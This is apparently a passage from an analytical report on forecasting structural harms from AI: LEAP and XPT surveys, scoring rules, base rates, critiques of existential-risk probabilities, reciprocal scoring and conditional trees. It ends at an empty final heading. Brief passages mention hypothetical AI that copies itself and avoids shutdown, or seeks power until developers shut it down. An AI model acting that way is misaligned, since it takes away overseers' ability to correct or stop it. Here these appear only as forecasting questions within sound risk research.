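Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP's panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and that the median superforecaster agreed on 50% by 2030.

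On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that the order did not count because the question was about a system's initial release, and both models were already on the market.

The score depends heavily on this ruling. If the order had counted, the 25% forecast for 2028 would have had a Brier score of 0.75² = 0.56, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If it does not count and nothing else happens by the deadline, the same forecast will score 0.25² = 0.06. The forecasters understood politics equally well in both cases. A newspaper reader might reasonably conclude that the panel failed to foresee a government crackdown that came the same week, even though a strict grader would record no error.

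Participants' reasons for their forecasts are more informative than the score. Those who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model showed AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They thought the EU might act first, using powers that took effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how a product is used rather than whether a company may release it. The first group was right that governments were close to acting, but the United States acted first, with an export-control order. The second group was right about the form of the intervention but expected it too late.

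The wording may raise another dispute. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This concerned a first release, but it isn't clear that a request counts as a restriction.

*AI 2027* makes a related forecast on its website that is even harder to grade, which is that major government intervention is unlikely before somebody builds an automated research engineer. Whether the order of 12 June disproves this depends on what counts as "major" and as an "automated research engineer". Stricter rules would let everyone agree on the result, though the question might then miss what readers care about.

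### What political forecasters can do

Outside AI, researchers have tested political forecasts on far more cases. Thomas Scherer reviewed over 100 books and articles for fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* and found good evidence that skilled judgement and statistical models both help. In one study of geopolitical questions, untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and an hour's training raised this to 41%. In another, people who compared a case with similar past cases in a structured way were right 46% of the time, against 32% for those who did not. The figure rose to 60% when they thought of several such cases or had direct experience of one.

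Specialists in a region forecast its affairs no better than other professionals did, and access to classified information made no difference. These results are closer to the border forecasts in Tetlock's 25-year study, in which specialists had no advantage, than to the nuclear forecasts. Scherer found little evidence that scenario-writing works, mainly because its practitioners have shown little interest in checking whether it does. Kokotajlo's essay is unusual because it was specific enough to grade.

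Statistical models of political instability can look very accurate. The best-known one came from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics funded by the US government. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone et al., 2010) describes the model, which used data from 1955 to 2003 to predict the *onset* of crises such as civil wars and reversals of democracy two years ahead. It uses only four variables: a country's type of government, its infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states and state-led discrimination. It distinguished countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80% accuracy.

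Such a figure is easy to misread because onsets of instability are rare. Suppose that instability begins in ten of 500 country-years (one country observed for one year), and that the model classifies 80% of both the stable and unstable cases correctly. It will flag eight of the ten unstable cases, but also 98 of the 490 stable ones, so only 8 of its 106 warnings, or about 7.5%, will be correct. That is still almost four times the base rate of 2%, which helps an official decide where to send more analysts, but it doesn't justify assuming that any particular flagged country will become unstable.

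It is much easier to predict that existing conditions will continue than to predict that something new will start. Suppose 30 of 150 countries are at war, and over the next year three of the wars end and two new ones begin. The rule "nothing will change" is right about 145 countries, or 97%, but misses both new wars. ViEWS, a public early-warning system developed by researchers in Sweden and Norway, forecasts political violence month by month, up to 36 months ahead. Its forecasts cover both new and continuing violence, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that it can predict new conflicts. In *ViEWS*, the paper that introduced the system, Hegre and colleagues (2019) reported that it accurately captured the long-term course of established violence and some of its spread to new areas, as in Cameroon. Forecasters of AI politics have few existing patterns to project forward, because most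 of their questions are about a first treaty, a first nationalisation or a first ban.

Experts can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, found that experts tend to be too pessimistic about it. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) therefore gives both the experts' median forecast and a version corrected for pessimism for each of six events. The events are specific and have deadlines, so the forecasts are about whether something new will happen.

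This kind of correction improves calibration but cannot improve discrimination, the ability to tell more likely events from less likely ones. Suppose events that experts gave a 40% chance have happened only 20% of the time. Changing every 40% to 20% makes the forecasts right on average, but two events that the experts considered equally likely still get the same probability. And if American democracy deteriorated faster than it had in the past, correcting for pessimism would weaken warnings that had become accurate. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study were well calibrated, so we can't assume that every expert on a danger exaggerates it.

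LEAP should eventually provide a larger record on AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute devoted one of its 2026 surveys to security and geopolitics, but those forecasts are too recent to provide much evidence about accuracy over several years. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) describes another survey from that year, in which many panellists observed that AI forecasting systems do well when data are plentiful but struggle with geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse and context matters. The same difficulty affects any statistical model of how states will respond to AI.

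### Trends and leaders

Kokotajlo forecast the size of AI models by extending the growth of the previous few years. This often works for computing power because the total combines many decisions. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 60% chance of buying a new cluster of chips next year, the expected number of buyers is 600, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 15. The number of buyers will be between about 570 and 630 in 95% of cases, even though nobody knows what any one company will do.

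Now suppose that one president has a 60% chance of banning chip exports. This is a single decision, so there is nothing to average. Even a forecaster who knows that the chance is exactly 60% can expect a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. To do better, the forecaster would need evidence about this decision that moves the probability towards 0% or 100%, such as the president's advisers, promises and fears, or what the other side might offer. Much of this evidence is secret.

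Companies respond to the same investment boom, buy from the same few suppliers and obey the same export rules, so their decisions are not independent and a trend in computing power can also break. Kokotajlo's worst economic forecast was about chip supply, because nearly all the new factories fell behind schedule. Still, chips and power stations take years to order and build, whereas a leader can reverse a policy within a day.

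The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and anyone who extrapolated from that would have forecast tighter controls. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide Future Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Trump administration decided to loosen the restrictions and sell China powerful AI chips, which could advance China's AI development by two to three years. If Aschenbrenner's critic is right, Beijing then discouraged its own companies from buying some of those chips. A simple model of the race would have predicted the opposite of what each government did.

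According to Nardo, the AI Futures Project deals with this by officially taking no position on politics and treating the political response as an outside input to its model. This protects the technical forecast from bad political guesses, but it leaves others to supply the political part of any structural forecast.

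## What do today's forecasts of structural harm say, and can they be trusted?

Several surveys ask experts for the probability of the harms themselves, including political ones. The most detailed is the ninth LEAP survey, from May and June 2026, which also contained the question about restricting AI releases. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for many of the forecasts under two scenarios for 2030. The scenarios are slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

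| Question | What counts | Median expert | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian economies | At least four of the ten largest economies are authoritarian by 2040 | About 25% if progress is rapid | Mostly structural |
| Global catastrophe from AI | Over a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period | By 2100, 2% if progress is slow and 10% if rapid | Mixed |
| Major harm event | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | Mostly accidents and misuse |
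| Cybercrime | Losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid | Misuse |

### Which questions measure structural harm?

The question about authoritarian economies comes closest. It uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which currently classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. With no assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect roughly as many in 2040 as today. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have joined them, and a 5% chance that at least three will.

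Democracies usually fail through the interaction of parties, courts, security forces and voters, so this mostly fits the definition of a structural harm. But the question counts every such failure, whether or not AI contributed to it. It also misses partial failures, because the index has a category for "hybrid regimes" between democracy and authoritarianism. If a government used AI to harass its opponents and tilt elections, the index might class the country as a hybrid regime, and the question would not count it.

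A 25% chance that at least two of the eight countries become authoritarian by 2040 requires only a modest risk in each. If the countries' fates were independent, a 12% chance for each, or about 0.9% a year, would be enough. The chance of at least three would then be 6%, close to the experts' 5%. But a structural cause would not affect each country independently. If AI surveillance weakened democracy in Italy, it would probably weaken it in France too, so failures would tend to cluster. An expert who expects this should give more than 6% to three or more failures. The 5% therefore looks low, though it is the median of many answers and may not reflect any one person's reasoning.

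The catastrophe question mixes all the kinds of harm. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI would be misuse, a disaster caused by a malfunctioning system would be an accident, and a nuclear war that grew out of an AI arms race would be structural. The institute's summary calls the event "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in another, and the war might fit only the second description. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others considered the main non-AI routes separate dangers. The median expert attributes about 67% of the century's catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. The question also leaves out structural harms that kill few people, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

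The other two questions provide little information about structural risk. Forecasters thought the major harm event would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Competition between companies might contribute to such an error, but forecasters weren't asked about that.

### A survey with separate structural categories

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives separate forecasts for two structural risks, "competitive dynamics" (races that push developers or states to release unsafe systems) and "power centralization". The forecasts come from a Delphi study in late 2025, in which 272 experts considered 24 risks, answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. On average, they gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe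 by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures, and power centralization an 18.0% chance. With pragmatic, cost-effective measures, these estimates fell to 7% and 11%.

The experts therefore seem to think that races are easier to curb than concentrated power. The two risks started at nearly the same level, so the difference is unlikely to come from higher starting points, which Saeri and colleagues caution may explain larger reductions. The comparison still calls for caution because the survey described the measures in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

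These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. Multiplying LEAP's 62% by the one-in-four chance that the harm event, if it happens, comes by 2031 gives about 15%. That is the probability of harm from any AI cause, with a threshold of only 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a similar probability to a catastrophe from competitive dynamics alone, with a threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The results differ partly because Saeri and colleagues also count intangible harms, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", and losses that build up without any single event. They also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians. Each of their experts rated only risks in his or her own field, which may have favoured people who find those risks alarming.

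Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk above or below 10%. We also can't add the 24 probabilities to get the chance of at least one catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several headings.

### How uncertainty compounds

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts depend on how fast AI advances. If slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and *p* is the chance of rapid progress, the overall chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is

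10% × *p* + 2% × (1 − *p*)

The calculation gives 3.6% if *p*, the chance of rapid progress, is 20%, and 6.8% if it is 60%. It leaves out the moderate scenario that LEAP has used in other surveys. The 23% from *Introducing LEAP* can't be used as *p* because it was a forecast of the panel's opinions, not a probability of rapid progress.

The forecast could also account for rivalry between great powers. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 15% with rapid progress and rivalry, 5% with rapid progress alone, 3% with rivalry alone and 1% with neither. If rivalry has a 50% chance whether or not progress is rapid, these figures reproduce LEAP's 10% with rapid progress and 2% without it. But we don't know the chance of rivalry any better than the chance of rapid progress.

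| | 20% chance of rivalry | 80% chance of rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of rapid progress | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| 60% chance of rapid progress | 4.8% | 8.8% |

Uncertainty about speed alone made the highest answer 1.9 times the lowest, and including rivalry raised this to 3.5 times. If the four invented probabilities could all be three times too high or too low, the answer could be anywhere between 0.8% and 27%. Errors in different factors may partly cancel, so the extremes are less likely than the middle, but a single median doesn't show the range. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LEAP's early surveys, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

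### Does a good short-range record help?

One way to narrow the range would be to trust the people with the best records. The XPT was designed partly to test this by having the same people make short-range and long-range forecasts. Its two main groups, experts and superforecasters, disagreed widely about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

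The two groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 questions to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also compared individuals, and found almost no correlation between their short-range accuracy and their estimates of any of the long-run risks.

Short-range skill may still matter, because a true correlation of 0.1 would usually go unnoticed in a group of 169 people. Thirty-eight questions also measure each person's skill only roughly, especially when several depend on the same surge in AI, and a rough measure makes any real correlation look weaker. But without a detectable correlation, nobody can currently use the XPT's results to choose between 3% and 0.38%. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters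 1%.

### Does debate help?

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group materially changed the other's views through debate, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to embarrass them. This could apply equally to sceptics who are sure that nothing will happen.

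A smaller experiment in 2023 gave participants a better chance to persuade each other. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, argue and hold video calls for eight weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports each group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk, not to anything the sceptics had said.

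The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they made similar forecasts of AI's capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow, including how well society would respond. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

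One question was about when AI will have displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the future", which is a plainly structural outcome. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since one reader asked whether it would count if people followed the advice of AI systems that faithfully represented their interests. The groups were much closer on the chance of AI doing severe harm over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

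Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points. The short-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, mattered even less.

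### Why small probabilities are hard to check

If reputation and debate can't settle the matter, we could in principle count outcomes. Suppose that one forecaster gives 1% to each of a set of rare events and another gives 3%. We want a test that wrongly rejects the 1% forecast only 5% of the time and correctly rejects it 80% of the time if the true figure is 3%. A standard approximation gives the number of resolved questions we need:

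*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) ÷ 0.02]² ≈ 240

With 240 questions, we would expect about two events if the first forecaster is right and seven if the second is. Distinguishing 25% from 50% by the same method takes only about 21 questions, so forecasts like the one that two more large democracies will fail are much easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe.

The questions also have to be independent, and structural harms are likely to be correlated because they share causes such as the speed of AI progress. By the formula for correlated results used earlier for AI benchmarks, an average correlation of only 0.05 makes 240 outcomes worth about 19 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more questions would never raise the total above 20.

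People also find small probabilities hard to express. The institute asked American college graduates the XPT's questions about extinction. Their median estimate was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about a million times lower when a follow-up survey gave examples of rare events and asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000". An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less affected. Still, if their estimates fell by a factor of only 1,000, 3% would become 0.003%.

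### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though not to people making them as an academic exercise. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They see three ways to justify a probability and argue that none works for existential risk from AI.

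The first method is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree. A Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but analysts could compare it with other withdrawals from international agreements. People have suggested comparing human extinction by AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

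A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they know from thousands of small impacts how frequency falls with size. No comparable law links small AI accidents to large ones, or computing power to the behaviour of governments.

The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, backed by a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor note that informed judgements differ enormously. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. They argue that a good record doesn't help either, because we can't tell from it whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same probabilities but raises any below 1%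 to 1%. They calculate that we would need about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

Those figures are so large because the two forecasters agree on ordinary questions, which are so numerous that they obscure the difference on rare ones. If we look only at events to which the second forecaster gives 1%, and their true probabilities average 0.5%, about 2,000 questions would be enough to show that the forecaster exaggerates. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the problem when they call the error undetectable, but they are right in practice about AI, since no one has 2,000 resolved questions on independent AI disasters.

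They also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it and to take up forecasting. They would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to trust anyone, because past research found that subject specialists forecast worse than trained forecasters. That preference has less support now that the two groups have been equally accurate on the XPT's first questions.

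This argument applies to some questions about structural harm more than others. Democracies have failed before, so an analyst can compare the 0.9% a year implied by LEAP's forecast with the historical record, though rapid AI progress might make that record a poor guide. AI as Normal Technology explicitly supports forecasting the economic, social and political effects of AI. The argument applies fully to a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which has no past cases, no accepted theory and no clear date.

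### Replies

Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. People who hold hearings on AI risk, for example, assume the danger is large enough to matter. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100. A government that rejects the rule purely on costs and benefits is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%, and nobody can challenge that figure if the government never states it. This is a good reason to ask for explicit forecasts, though they may still be inaccurate.

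Uncertainty also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and one reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the danger is small.

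Another reader objected that forecasts of AI risk can't assume that nobody will take precautions, which is an especially serious problem for structural risks. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building a product, and governments are already reacting. A forecast of 10% therefore includes an unstated forecast of everyone's precautions, and two people who agree about the technology may give different figures because they expect different laws.

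*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that we keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. If you can see only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. The evidence guarantees a star on only one face in six, which Lohn calls "belief", but as many as four in six could have one, which Lohn calls "plausibility". The gap between the two shows how much you don't know. A government would want to know whether an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe has solid evidence both ways or almost none.

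The method shows how much experts don't know but doesn't reduce their ignorance. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they treat the remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they treat it as evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. Lohn concedes that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts' ratings of their own evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities.

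Comparisons between scenarios may be more reliable than the probabilities. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so part of each number may reflect a general tendency to worry. If LEAP's experts exaggerate every danger fivefold, the true figures for slow and rapid progress are 0.4% and 2% instead of 2% and 10%. Rapid progress is still five times as dangerous, though the difference shrinks from 8 percentage points to 1.6. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. But showing people two scenarios side by side encourages them to give different answers, and the panel's shared view could still be wrong.

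Even if the comparison is accurate, a government cannot infer from it how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. Suppose great-power rivalry causes both rapid progress and catastrophe, and speed itself does no harm. Suppose also that catastrophe has a 12% chance with rivalry and no chance without it, and that rivalry is present in five sixths of rapid-progress worlds and one sixth of slow-progress ones. The correct forecasts would then be 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress, the same as in LEAP, but a law that slowed AI and left the rivalry in place would prevent no catastrophes.

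## Can a forecast be tested before its outcome is known?

A government deciding on AI policy in 2026 can't wait until 2100 to learn which forecasters were right about a catastrophe. The Brier score can't be calculated until the outcome is known. Researchers have therefore tried to judge forecasts against substitutes that are easier to observe, such as other people's forecasts, the verdict of a later panel, or earlier events that would change the distant forecast, but a forecaster can do well by any of these standards and still be wrong about the catastrophe.

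### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose paying skilled forecasters to predict one another's answers:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. Each person predicts the median of the other team's forecasts.
3. The organisers pay people more the closer they came to that median, using the squared difference.

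Scoring a forecast against another team's median forecast doesn't require knowing whether the harm will happen. If that median is 20%, a forecaster who wrote 30% has a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, and one who wrote 22% has a squared error of 0.02² = 0.0004.

The method rewards honest work if you expect the other team to research the question carefully and report what they find, because your own careful research is then the best guide to what they will say. But people can also agree with little or no research. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that one of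 the three always does the serious modelling, the other two can win only by matching that person's answer.

In their mathematical model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and the best answer is a weighted average:

*f* = (*αx* + *πy*) ÷ (*α* + *π*)

Here *x* is the forecaster's own estimate of the truth, *y* is the average forecast they expect from others, and *α* and *π* are the weights they put on the truth and the prize. If everyone's evidence is independent and unbiased, and they know nothing else, *x* and *y* are equal, so the honest forecast is also the best one for winning the prize. But suppose a forecaster believes 30%, expects the others to say 10%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best answer is then (30 + 4 × 10) ÷ 5 = 14%. People who expected fast AI progress have often been in this position in recent years, and reciprocal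 scoring would have rewarded them for moving towards a consensus that was too low.

Karger and colleagues argue that this matters less with forecasters who have good records, because there is less reason to expect them to be biased. Large teams also reduce the temptation to ignore obscure evidence. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Keeping team members anonymous makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on their answers in advance.

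### Does reciprocal scoring work?

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the same prizes by lottery.

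The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate. Their median errors were 0.19 and 0.18 standard deviations lower than the control group's, and the difference between the two incentive groups could easily be due to chance. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of estimates, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better.

This is good evidence that people work as hard to predict experts as to predict events. It is weaker evidence for forecasts of the distant future, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the people trying to match them were predicting the answers of a panel that had a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, neither the panel nor the people predicting its answers can expect to be scored against the outcome, and both could drift towards whatever answer seems respectable.

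A second study shows that forecasters can agree closely and still share an error. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19, with and without each of 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 between their estimates of deaths prevented in 2020. But their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the count had almost reached 317,000 by late September.

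The forecasters had considered the 2020 toll possible. Their median answers gave a 25% chance of more than 333,000 deaths and a 5% chance of more than 450,000. Still, a forecaster whose best estimate was 379,000 would have lost money to one who wrote 280,000 if the other team's median was close to the combined median. Two teams can make the same mistake without communicating if they read the same epidemiological models.

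Of the 19 forecasters who completed a follow-up survey, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, but estimated that their answers differed from their beliefs by only about 15% on average.

Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people when other measures were already in place. It gave less support to the teams' top choice among single policies, a strict three-week stay-at-home order. Agreement between teams was therefore a reasonable sign that they had done the work, but it didn't show how far to trust the result. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but they acknowledge that the gains might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

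### Letting a later panel decide

Some outcomes will be easier to judge once they have happened, even though nobody can write an exact rule for them now. For these, the organisers can describe the possible outcomes and name a group of judges who will vote at a later date, and the forecasters predict the judges' verdict. The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists is a simple version with one judge.

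Unlike the other team in reciprocal scoring, the judges will have seen what happened. This makes the method attractive for structural harms. No existing statistic measures whether a country's officials still make the important decisions or mostly approve what AI systems recommend, but a panel of political scientists could judge this in 2035.

The main danger is that readers will mistake a forecast of how a panel will later judge an event for a forecast of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute made this mistake when it first reported LEAP's 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one in December 2030 as the best match for reality.

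Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the question had not asked for a probability. Someone who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario would give the same answer, 30%, as someone who was 99% sure.

LEAP scored this question by squared error, so a forecaster's best answer was the average share they expected. That average leaves out some of the information in their forecast.

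| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 95% |
| Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it does not | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share | 23% | 23% |

B thinks rapid progress is twice as likely as A does, but A expects more of the panel to exaggerate, so they give the same answer.

After a second critic raised the point, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its research director, Ezra Karger, replied that the point did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. But rewording the report cannot recover the probabilities that readers wanted. Some respondents probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.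 The answers therefore mix forecasts of the panel with forecasts of AI.

The institute had good reason to use this format, because it can score a prediction of a vote and reward people for accuracy. A better survey would ask forecasters for both their own probability of rapid progress, which nobody could score, and a prediction of the panel's verdict. It would also help if the people who judged the outcome were not the ones who had forecast it. LEAP's panellists are due to vote on a question that they forecast themselves, and someone who predicted slow progress may be reluctant to admit that it was fast.

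### Choosing questions that would change the forecast

Another approach is to look for earlier events that bear on the distant one. Suppose that a structural harm has a 10% chance of happening by 2060. A certain event before 2030 has a 60% chance of happening if the harm is coming and a 20% chance if it is not. The total chance of seeing the event is

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24

If the event happens, the chance of the harm rises to 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25% by Bayes' rule. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.04 ÷ 0.76, or about 5%. On average, the forecast moves up or down by about 7 percentage points.

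Now suppose almost everyone expects an event, which has a 99% chance of happening if the harm is coming and a 95% chance if it is not. Seeing the event raises the forecast only from 10% to 10.4%. Not seeing it would lower the forecast to about 2%, but the chance of that is less than 5%. On average, the forecast moves by only 0.7 percentage points, a tenth as much as in the first case. A forecaster can therefore learn almost nothing about the harm from a question that is interesting, precise and easy to resolve.

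McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this reasoning to find better questions about human extinction from AI by 2100:

1. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, and asked each for a probability of extinction.
2. Each person named events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070.
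3. Question writers turned these into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
4. After a quick filter, eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each of 13 events, and the chance of extinction if it happened. Eleven experts did the same for a few questions each.
5. The researchers calculated what share of each person's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average. By this measure, the two invented questions above score about 10% and 0.7%.

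A conditional tree joins several events in sequence and gives a different probability of extinction at the end of each branch. In one tree, the superforecasters' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% on the branch where experts judge extinction-level pathogens to be feasible by 2030 and AI then unintentionally kills over a million people without an effective response. The superforecasters gave that branch a 2.8% chance.

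The table shows some of the results. Between four and six experts answered each of these questions.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: chance of event | Experts: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money, by 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
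| No AGI exists that is both capable and aligned, by 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |
| AI arms race or a crowded private market, by 2030 | 39% | 0.3% | 38% | 0.4% |
| Failing institutions, by 2050 | 31% | 0.3% | 43% | 0.3% |

Among questions resolving in 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. The comparison favours the new method, since the same eight people had helped filter the 75 questions, and popular questions aren't designed to be informative about extinction. But the size of the gap suggests that much of the effort on forecasting sites goes into questions that would change few minds about the long run. Metaculus has since invited the public to forecast four of the best new questions (*Conditional Trees*, 2024).

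The individual scores are much less reliable. One superforecaster gave the event at the top of the table a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For that person, the question would remove 25% of the uncertainty. Without this one answer, the superforecasters' average would have been about 0.5% instead of 3.6%.

### What the trees miss about structural risk

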